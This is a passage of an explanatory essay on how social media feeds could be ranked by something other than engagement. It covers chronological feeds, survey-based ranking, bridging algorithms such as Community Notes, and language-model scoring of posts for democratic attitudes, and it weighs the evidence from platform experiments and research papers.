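Mosseri warned of lower engagement. Constantin answers that the bill exists because legislators see time on the platform as part of the harm, so Mosseri was describing the result they want. Hutchinson likewise thinks that less scrolling might be good for society, even though it is bad for the companies' income.

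A platform that records only time spent can't tell whether a new feed is less moreish or just duller. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user whose impulses conflict with what they want, one user looked at 19 items per session, ten that they wanted and nine on impulse, for a net benefit of 1. Suppose a new feed shortens the session to 15 items, a 21% fall close to the one on Facebook. If the new feed is less moreish, the user may drop four of the impulsive items, and the net benefit rises to 5. If it is duller, the user may want only six items and still scroll through nine more on impulse. The net benefit then falls to −3, and the user would be better off not opening the app.

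Whether people come back is a better clue. In the companies' long tests, users with chronological feeds were less likely to return, and in the model, a far-sighted user stops returning when the app is no longer worth opening. This supports Mosseri's view but isn't conclusive, because someone who used to open the app out of habit will also return less often once the habit weakens.

His claim about satisfaction is more relevant than his claim about engagement because it concerns what people report rather than how long they stay. Outside evidence shows no effect that large, though it comes from X rather than Instagram. Participants in the Twitter audit liked the ranked tweets only very slightly more than the chronological ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. Instagram's satisfaction scores could still fall sharply if most of what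 people enjoy there now comes from accounts they never followed.

There is also little evidence that less scrolling makes people happier. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, a 20% cut would bring a fifth of the small gain that people got from giving up Facebook or Instagram in 2020. That is about 0.01 SD, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Some people would gain much more than the average, particularly those who are trying to use the app less and failing. Any gain also depends on users spending the time saved on something better than another app, such as TikTok.

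People who choose chronological feeds don't seem to be trying to use social media less. In the X study, they used the platform slightly more often than people on the ranked feed, and 73% of them used it for serious news, compared with 68% of ranked-feed users. They may choose chronological feeds to see everything from the sources they picked, regardless of how much time they spend.

Australia's rules could provide better evidence than any of the tests so far, if platforms have to publish how many people choose the feed of followed accounts and how many later switch back. If someone chooses that feed, scrolls a fifth less, and keeps it when offered the choice again six months later, they probably haven't lost anything they wanted.

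## Can a feed be ranked by what users say they value?

A chronological feed ignores anything users could tell the platform about individual posts. The platform could instead ask users about posts and rank by their answers. The questions it should ask depend on what makes a feed good for the person reading it.

### Four ideas of what is good for a user

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Their main theories would have a feed measure different things.

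| What is good for a person | What a feed would measure | Nearest thing platforms use |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure: feeling good and not feeling bad | Mood during and after use | Surveys on whether a video was funny or entertaining |
| Satisfied preferences: getting what they want | What they choose or ask for | Engagement, or "Do you want to see more posts like this?" |
| Informed preferences: getting what they would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly | What they endorse after reflection | "Was this worth your time?" |
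| Objective goods: having friendship, knowledge, health and so on, whether or not they want them | How much of these goods they have | Quality scores, or surveys about support from friends |

Suppose a man's feed includes a report that a drug company is recalling his blood pressure pills. The report spoils his evening, and he would rather have watched football, so it does badly on mood and on his actual preferences. It does well on informed preferences, because he would have wanted to read it if he had known what it contained. It would do well on objective goods even if he preferred not to know. A supporter of the pleasure theory could reply, perhaps rightly, that staying healthy will bring him more pleasure over the years, but a platform can only measure his mood this week.

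Researchers who rank by survey answers are mostly trying to capture informed preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes stated preferences as a proxy for what users would choose after careful consideration. How good the proxy is depends on how the platform collects and uses the answers.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

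To rank by survey answers, platforms ask a small random sample of users about single posts, predict everyone else's answers and give the prediction a weight in the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the workshop, Jonathan Stray points out that the technology for predicting survey answers is the same as for predicting whether someone will click.

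Surveying a random sample of users makes the answers harder to skew, because people can't volunteer to take part. By contrast, a small minority of users produce most likes and comments, and organised groups sometimes report posts in bulk to bury them.

The most detailed recent account is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which covers Facebook's short videos. Randomly chosen viewers rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict whether the rating will be high or low, mostly from the main ranking model's engagement predictions. In effect, the survey answers help set the weight given to each kind of engagement. Videos with a high predicted match then get a modest boost, and those with a low one are ranked lower.

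When Facebook's previous rule of thumb marked a video as matching a user's interests, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%, and it found 66.1% of the matching videos instead of 45.4%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

So ranking a feed by users' survey answers does not always reduce engagement. But the new ranking was bound to do well on the survey question, because it had learned to predict the answers. The question is also about relevance, and someone who wishes they watched less celebrity gossip could still truthfully answer that a gossip video matches their interests "a great deal".

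Predictions of survey answers are often weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, then when the model rates one post above another, the user will agree only about 56% of the time. Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because it chooses a few posts from a large pool. The 10% of posts with the highest predictions would score about 0.35 standard deviations (SD) above average in users' real answers. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the ranked feed beat the chronological one on stated preference by only 0.06 SD. A platform that gives these predictions a small weight in its ranking will get only part of the possible gain.

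According to leaked documents, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to rank political content in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test. This suggests that people consider much misinformation a waste of time, even when they aren't asked whether it is true. The test was too short to show whether publishers would adapt to the change.

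The other result comes from the small "X" that removes a post from the feed. Facebook users give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but the company used them to train a model that predicts dislike. When it added that prediction to the ranking, survey answers improved by 3.3% on whether posts were "worth your time", by 3.9% on whether they helped people understand political issues, and by 4.3% on whether they led to useful political discussions. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. These gains are small, but they are more convincing than a rise in answers that a model was trained to predict, because this model was trained on a different signal.

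### The question changes the answer

People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" The second question in each pair invites people to consider others. It may also get a more honest answer, since it is easier to admit that a post would anger other people than that it angered you.

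The answers a survey offers matter too, because most people give a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, which makes it hard to tell a good post from an excellent one. YouTube dealt with this by offering "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

A platform can get the survey result it wants by choosing how the question is worded. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion. Users would answer sincerely, but the company would already have decided which posts it wanted them to rate poorly.

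Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three survey questions about videos on a large platform. The researchers, all at Meta, collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. They tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would watch videos again the next day. Without any survey answer, the predictions were right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. Adding their answers about how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83%.

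A video can evidently be worth someone's time without affecting whether they open the app tomorrow. The question about returning did best because it was closest to what the researchers wanted to forecast. Moreish content should also do well on that question, since Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest, having emptied the bowl of chips, might honestly answer that he was "very likely" to come back for more.

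Bakhshi and colleagues next predicted users' answers and used the predictions in a live ranking for 14 days. The ranking boosted videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76, took points from those below 0.38 in proportion to the shortfall, and left other scores unchanged. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by just 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Much of the difference between the forecasts and the live results is probably because the forecasts used people's real answers, while the live ranking used predictions based largely on behaviour the platform was already recording.

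### Inferring value from behaviour

Because data on users' behaviour is far more plentiful than their answers, some researchers try to infer what people value from what they do. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about a user and a tweet, and use clicks, replies and other actions as evidence of it. They applied this approach to three days of Twitter notifications that recommended tweets to millions of users.

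The method needs one action, called the anchor, whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. The method then uses this assumption to infer what the other actions mean.

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they have clicked, then they don't value 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70%, of those notifications. A click would then mean only a 30% chance that the user values the tweet.

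But people often click to find out what a tweet is about, and only then decide they don't want it. If they press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click, then 35% of clicked notifications are unwanted (1.4% ÷ 4%), and a clicked notification has a 65% chance of being valued.

The real model behaved similarly. Before the researchers accounted for people clicking on a tweet first and judging it later, the model put the chance that a clicked tweet was valued at 32%, below its starting estimate of 50%. With that correction, the figure rose to 65%. Other actions were stronger evidence of value: 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link, 93% for replying and 95% for staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

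The model can also account for combinations of actions, which an ordinary weighted sum cannot. A long stay in the app indicated a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked it inside the app, where they might have stayed anyway. When habits change, as they did when Twitter's videos began to play automatically, engineers can rerun the calculation on new data instead of choosing new weights by hand.

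The model's weak point is its anchor, the "See less often" button. Milli, Belli and Hardt observe that people sometimes reply because they are angry, yet their model counts a reply as strong evidence of value. People who enjoy a fight, or can't resist one, seldom press the button, and neither do people scrolling on impulse, so the model can detect dislike only when it leads someone to press it.

It also relied on a rough assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its software chose. The researchers checked that the resulting order of actions looked sensible. They argued against testing the measure with engagement figures, because it was meant to differ from engagement, and suggested comparing it with survey answers instead.

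### Quality scores and long-run retention

A quality score doesn't depend on the viewer, so it fits the idea that some things are good for people whatever they want. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has paid raters to judge whether posts inform, connect or entertain. It has also measured a website's quality by the number of visitors it attracts without Facebook's help.

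A single score for each video can't account for differences between viewers. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. YouTube has partly addressed this by changing its recommendations to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who did the most of it.

Platforms use quality scores partly because they believe the scores bring people back. In YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos and Facebook's two-year test, quality scores reduced use at first and increased it later. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

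This makes long-run retention look like a good objective in itself. Stray argued in the same interview that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. YouTube now says one of its two goals is to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction".

Stray's argument works for users who can judge a feed and leave if it disappoints them, but less well for people who keep misjudging how long they will stay, or who stay only because their friends do. Retention is also what the company needs from its users, so the company has little reason to look for cases where people return against their own interests.

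Surveys don't automatically correct this. Several platforms at the workshop had found that at least one of their survey models was associated with better retention, while other survey questions were not. If a company tries ten questions and keeps the one that brings people back most, its real objective is retention. It would be ranking by what users value only if it kept a question that users had good reason to answer carefully, even when that meant fewer visits.

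### Asking about months instead of single posts

Friendship and support build up over time, and no single post provides them. In the WIRED essay *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) described a study with Meta that would rank Facebook posts by their longer-term effects. Over three months, researchers would repeatedly ask paid volunteers about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends online and getting useful advice, using questions from an established scale of online social support. A model would learn which sources and topics in people's feeds were associated with more positive answers later. The researchers would then repeat the experiment, choosing the posts that the model predicted would lead to the most positive answers.

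The second round is essential because the first can't show that friends' posts helped. People with many close friends see more of their friends' posts and also feel better supported, whatever the ranking does. The model would also have few survey answers to learn from, since someone who sees 200 posts a day and answers a survey every two weeks gives one answer for every 2,800 posts.

The outside researchers had a contractual right to publish, and to explain publicly if the project stopped. In March 2023 they expected to start later that year, but no results seem to have appeared since. More broadly, *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), a paper on a news service built for research, found little or no published work on how people's experience of recommendations changes over time.

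Even a successful study might not have changed overall well-being, since the platforms' own tests rarely have. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but overall well-being did not change.

### Do people mean what they say?

Kim and colleagues studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. All of them had said they wanted high-quality information, but had often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers less reliable. The participants blamed the mismatch on feeds that put engagement first. To limit flattering answers about their own tastes, the researchers then asked each of them to put together a news feed for a fictional person.

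The participants built feeds that were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and they found their own feeds more satisfying. They prioritised trustworthiness and a range of views, but also included entertainment and content the fictional person would find relevant. This suggests that feeds built on stated preferences need not be earnest and dull.

The evidence is thin, though. The researchers deliberately left out four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is. People may also choose more responsibly for somebody else than for themselves. A better test is whether people keep to such choices in their own feeds. In a large Facebook experiment, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) found that prompting people to choose their news sources brought those sources closer to their stated preferences. It also made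 the sources less partisan, and that change lasted.

The small number of answers causes a different error. Bakhshi and colleagues' 64,000 answers on returning average about 3,500 per country, before dividing them by language, age or topic. When a small group gives so few answers, a model will tend to predict that the group's members want what similar-looking users want. Staff at the workshop reported that the same model could do well on cats and badly on politics. People who skip surveys may also differ from those who answer. Meta's researchers adjust for age, region and activity, but they can't adjust for differences the company hasn't recorded.

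A larger sample does not help if the feed itself has shaped users' answers. A platform could check for this by randomly assigning users to different rankings for a year, then asking them all to rate the same posts. If users whose feeds had been full of celebrity gossip rated gossip higher than the others did, the feed had probably changed their taste. It is harder to say whether that change was bad. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. A platform could follow his advice by giving users each feed for a month and asking which they wanted to keep, though the order in which they tried the feeds might affect their answer.

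### When somebody else bears the cost

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video mocking a waiter's accent, and most say it was worth their time. Their answers may be honest, well considered and uninfluenced by the feed. A ranking based on those answers would promote the video. The waiter will probably never get the survey, and if he did, his answer would be one among thousands.

Surveys about people's overall experience can pick up some of this harm. Meta has regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they encountered bullying, harassment or other problems in the past seven days. In 2020, Instagram learned from such answers that its recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. But these answers don't identify the post responsible, so the ranking formula can't use them directly.

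Asking viewers whether a post is good for the world invites them to consider the person it targets, but this helps less when the target is a political opponent. Twitter feeds rebuilt from users' stated preferences contained about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement-ranked feeds did, and a committed partisan may sincerely believe that such attacks do the world good. To correct for this, the platform would need to know what the people under attack thought of the post, because more answers from the same partisans would not help.

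## Should a feed favour posts that opposing groups both approve of?

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. It takes into account what a user's opponents think of a post as well as what the user thinks, while a ranking built on each user's own answers leaves out the opponents' opinions.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, want feeds to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" without removing disagreement. No ranking formula can measure trust directly, so they look for a substitute and consider "diverse approval" the most promising. It gives a post credit when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. These people need not agree with the post. A hunter, for example, may reject an argument for gun control and still think it fair. Diverse approval also differs from showing people more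 posts from the other side, which some research suggests can increase hostility.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a platform's users are left-wing and half are right-wing. The table shows the share of each group that approves of each of three posts.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users who approve | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Right-wing users who approve | 10% | 40% | 20% |
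| Average | 45% | 40% | **55%** |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.16 | **0.18** |
| Lower of the two | 10% | **40%** | 20% |

Averaging the two groups' approval shares ranks A above B, because A's high approval on the left outweighs its low approval on the right. Multiplying the shares ranks B above A. The product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both approve.

Diverse approval also differs from majority approval. If left-wing users made up 80% of the platform, 66% of all users would approve of A and still only 40% of B. The products would stay the same, because each group counts equally whatever its size.

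Whether post B or post C ranks higher depends on the formula. C's product is slightly higher than B's because very strong support on one side partly makes up for weak support on the other. Ranking posts by the lower of the two shares is a stricter rule and would put B well ahead.

To use either rule, a platform has to know which group each person belongs to, and few users declare their politics.

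### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known working system gets round this problem, though it rates short notes instead of ranking posts. Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers write notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a note appeared under the post if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In February 2022 Twitter replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It predicts every rating as a sum of four parts:

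predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's own merit, meaning whatever support the other parts do not explain.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. Each viewpoint is a number, positive on one side of the main disagreement and negative on the other. The product is therefore positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

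Only the note's own merit determines whether it is displayed. A note appears if its merit is 0.40 or higher and is classed as not helpful if its merit is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

In an invented example, the general level is 0.3, all raters have average leniency (0), and viewpoints are +0.8 for left-wing raters and −0.8 for right-wing ones.

| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's merit | Displayed? |
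|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Left says "helpful", right says "not helpful" | 0.63 | 0.20 | No |
| Left says "helpful", nobody on the right has rated it | 0.67 | 0.17 | No |

In the second row, the viewpoint match adds 0.5 for left-wing raters and subtracts 0.5 for right-wing ones. That gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches their ratings exactly. Ten thousand more "helpful" ratings from the left would leave the note's merit at 0.20. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the match term absorbs the support of a one-sided coalition, however large and unanimous.

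In the third row, the ratings can't show whether the left likes the note because it is good or because it is left-wing. The algorithm decides between these explanations by penalising large numbers, five times more heavily for merit and leniency than for viewpoints. It therefore attributes support to viewpoint where it can, so a note needs approval from both sides to earn a high merit score.

### Finding the sides without asking

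The software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with random values for these viewpoints, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to reduce the errors. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. The method can run in any country without a list of its parties.

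This approach assumes that each person rates from a fairly stable viewpoint, that one number can describe that viewpoint, and that the biggest pattern of disagreement among raters is the one worth bridging. The first assumption has good support. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that contributors tend to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study of 13 countries found that the viewpoints learned from ratings line up with an independent left–right scale.

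Starting with a single number was also sensible, because the early notes had only about ten ratings each, and Wojcik and colleagues found that a second number added little. They expected to add more numbers as the system grew, but X's models still use one.

### Is cross-group approval a sign of quality?

In 2020, Facebook staff studying how to rank comments found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content engaging only one side. Signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful, respectful language. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study from leaked documents and report that staff at several other platforms had the same impression of diverse engagement.

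Part of this correlation may arise because comments on uncontroversial subjects are both more polite and more widely liked. To measure approval rather than engagement, a platform would also need to count likes or survey answers and leave out replies, because a furious argument draws comments from all sides, as BuzzFeed found in 2018.

Twitter's researchers tested approval more directly by surveying users about misleading tweets. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, and people who saw one chosen by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans found the bridging method's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

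The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, and the top scorer usually does well partly by luck. In a fresh survey the chosen algorithm's figure was 26%, but that survey didn't include a voting rule for comparison. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or reshare the posts. That is good evidence that notes work, but it doesn't show that bridging picks better notes.

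Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) ran an outside check in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asking ten people to judge 160 notes, half from before the 2022 switch and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but chance could explain the difference. They also found that the bridging rule gave a verdict on fewer notes than the majority rule.

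### Few notes appear, and most appear late

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 10% of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 were displayed, and that 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report that 9.0% of recent notes by people were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI programs and only 1.8% of "collaborative" notes, which X's Grok drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions.

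By January 2025, 88% of all notes ever written were still waiting for more ratings, and only 4% had been judged unhelpful.

Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting keeps halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts happen before the note appears.

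Bridging causes only part of the delay. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anybody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. AI programs that write notes can shorten the first wait, but they may lengthen the second by leaving fewer raters for each note.

Reusing notes would save raters work. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, another social network. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after raters had approved the note.

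The shortage of raters affects small languages most. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings and 7.8% of them were displayed, compared with 37 ratings and 10.9% for all notes. After adjustment for the number of ratings, the Greek display rate rose to 11.7%, so the bridging rule itself seems to treat Greek notes no worse than others.

### From notes to a whole feed

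Success with notes does not guarantee success with feeds. X can show no note if none passes, but a feed must always choose a next post. Raters of notes also answer a specific question about helpfulness, whereas a like on a post can mean that it was funny, that it was true or that the author is a friend.

A feed also influences who can approve of a post by choosing who sees it. Suppose a platform shows a left-wing post to 1,000 people on the left and to 20 on the right who it predicts will enjoy it. Approval from those 20 is weak evidence of what other right-wing users would think. To measure each group's approval properly, the platform would have to show some posts to people who probably won't like them.

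A note's merit score is also the same for every reader. A feed ranked by such a score alone would show everyone the same posts, including strangers' holiday photos. Platforms would more likely add bridging to the ranking formula as one prediction among many, and might apply it only to political posts.

One of the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested on Facebook, X and Reddit took roughly this approach, replacing posts on political and social issues with others on such issues that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The method can score a new post before anyone has rated it, but it relies on the model's predictions of what each party likes. If the predictions for Republicans rest on a stereotype, the feed will favour posts that fit it.

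### Would the feed become bland?

Ovadya and Thorburn concede that ranking by diverse approval could fill feeds with cat videos. A video that 70% of each group likes would do nothing for political understanding, but the product of its approval rates would be 0.49, three times that of post B in the example.

A platform can avoid this by comparing political posts only with each other, as the ranking in Stray and colleagues' test did. Some blandness would remain, because a tribute to firefighters would still outrank a serious proposal to raise the pension age. The platform could add a separate score for substance, but it would then also have to judge what counts as substance.

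Bridging may also protect the status quo. Many reforms began with passionate support on one side and almost none on the other. If a feed multiplies the two groups' approval rates, a campaign that 70% of one group and 5% of the other approve of scores only 0.035, so few people would be likely to see it.

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to improve conflict, not end it, and that opponents can approve of how a case is made without accepting it. They also point out that existing rankings influence conflict too, with far less scrutiny. That is fair, but their point about approval depends on people separating respect from agreement. Community Notes asks raters only whether a note is helpful, and their answers still tend to follow party lines. A bridging feed would probably handicap some worthwhile campaigns, and the handicap would grow with the weight given to bridging.

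### Minorities and unpopular truths

If the left and the right share a prejudice, a feed that favours posts both approve of may promote it. Suppose a post mocking a small minority that belongs to neither side wins approval from 60% of the left, 60% of the right and nobody in the minority. Multiplying the left's and right's approval rates gives 0.36, a high score. Counting the minority as a third group reduces the score to zero.

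Counting the minority as a third group lets it block attacks but does not get its unpopular claims heard. If 90% of its members approve of a complaint about mistreatment, but only 15% of each of the two larger groups do, the product of the three approval rates is 0.02. A dull post that 40% of every group likes scores 0.064. A platform could deal with attacks through separate rules and keep the weight on bridging low enough for minority authors to reach their own followers.

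True statements can divide people in the same way. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their method needs some agreement between the parties and, in an extreme case, might work only on trivial topics.

X does display some notes on divisive topics, though a smaller share than on scams, which hardly anyone defends. By Andreou and Sirivianos's count, 9.0% of notes on COVID and vaccines were displayed, as were 7.4% on elections and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza, compared with 27.2% on scams. These figures don't show how many of the undisplayed notes were correct. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), however, political bias among honest raters could keep most of the helpful notes from appearing.

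Defenders can answer that a note one side rejects would probably not have persuaded that side, and that leaving a post without a note does not endorse it. Readers may still take the missing note as an endorsement. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate.

The answer is weaker still for feeds. If a true but divisive note doesn't win approval from both sides, the original post stays uncorrected. But if a bridging feed ranks a true post low because it is divisive, fewer people see it, and a comforting falsehood that both sides like may take its place. To promote accuracy, a platform would need to measure it separately.

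### Which division should count?

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. In a separate test on ratings left out of the fitting, adding the second number reduced the typical prediction error from 0.309 to 0.290, and adding a third reduced it only to 0.289. The first number corresponds to the left-right political divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

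Two conservatives may differ sharply in that trust. If both rate a note about vaccines as helpful, they have agreed despite this difference, but a model with only one number treats it as agreement between similar people. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second number and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

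Adding the second number alone would not get these notes published, because their merit scores are low in both versions of the model. Statistics can show how many divisions there are but not which ones a platform should bridge, so X would have to decide whether a note must win agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

The choice would be harder for a feed used in countries divided by religion, region or ethnicity. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that bridging one divide can worsen another. For example, a post that unites left and right against immigrants worsens the divide between immigrants and other residents.

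### Gaming and adapting

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the basic algorithm's threshold with fewer than ten ratings. X has since added defences. Counting votes is more vulnerable to simple cheating, because any large group of accounts can win by numbers alone.

People who post may also adapt to the ranking without cheating. Ovadya and Thorburn wonder what "bridging-bait" would look like. It might be posts about lost dogs and brave nurses. But if someone takes the insults out of a serious argument so that opponents will read it, the ranking has worked as intended.

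The closest evidence on adaptation comes from the volunteers on Community Notes. Bertani and colleagues found that after the switch to bridging, ratings divided contributors less neatly into two camps, even among people who were active both before and after it. Yet the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes on Twitter in 2022 could have contributed to both trends. Bertani and colleagues suggest that negativity rose because contributors must earn the right to write notes by rating well, and it is easier to spot an obvious flaw than to check a good note's sources. Rewarding agreement across groups may therefore make people less partisan without making them less negative towards each other.

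## Should civic or moral values be written into the ranking?

Favouring posts that opposing groups both approve of is an indirect way to make a feed less hostile. A platform could instead name the quality it wants more or less of, have software score every post for that quality, and add the score to the ranking formula. Until recently this was impractical for most values, because users could "like" a post but had no similar way to report that it made them trust their neighbours less. A large language model can now score each post by applying a written definition of the quality.

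### From a survey question to a ranking score

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) developed and named the method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They started from eight attitudes that political scientists had measured in a study of 32,059 people: dislike of the other party's supporters, reluctance to mix with them, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, rejection of facts that favour the other side, and support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence.

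Surveys measure these attitudes in people, for example by asking whether their party should refuse to accept elections it loses. To rank posts, Jia and colleagues turned each attitude into a rule for rating, from 1 to 3, how strongly a post would promote it in readers. Under the rule for dislike of the other party, a post starts at 1 and gains one point for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. A post's eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

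Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. They then gave GPT-4 the rules they had used, refined the wording on about half of the posts and tested it on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the hand ratings. But it agreed with the researchers no better than chance on support for undemocratic practices, partly because they had found almost no such support in the test posts.

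Such a total can reverse the order of the two posts in the invented example, a friend's news (post A) and an angry political post (post B). With a weight of 15 on comments, A scored 0.40 and B scored 0.95. Suppose the model gives A the minimum total of 8 and B a total of 16, and the platform converts these to 0 and 0.5. With a weight of −1.2 on the converted total, B loses 0.6 and drops to 0.35, just below A. Any negative weight larger than 1.1 in size would also put B below A. The definition of hostility comes from social science here, but somebody at the platform still has to choose the weight.

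Jia and colleagues tested a blunter version on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans in March 2023. Most participants read a mock feed of 60 political posts in one of six arrangements, and the rest saw no feed. The table compares each group's feelings towards the other party with those of the group whose feed was ranked by engagement.

| What participants saw | Degrees warmer towards the other party |
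|---|---|
| No feed at all | 8.1 |
| Most anti-democratic posts last | 5.0 |
| Newest posts first | 4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | 4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | 3.2 (could be chance) |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | 1.0 (could be chance) |

Sorting by democratic attitudes worked, but no better than putting the newest posts first, so the result is stronger evidence against engagement ranking than for the new objective. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices. The sorting had about the same effect when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4's ratings instead of their own.

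### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

A mock feed made up entirely of politics shows people an unusually large amount of it. Several of the same researchers then tried the method on real feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, November 2025). The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, describes the experiment in detail.

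They used a reranking extension, a browser add-on that reorders a real feed without the platform's help. Whenever a participant loaded X's "For you" feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts before it appeared and sent it to the researchers' server. One model identified the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked those for the eight attitudes. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile or anti-democratic. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the political posts met this threshold, which was roughly a tenth of all the posts people saw.

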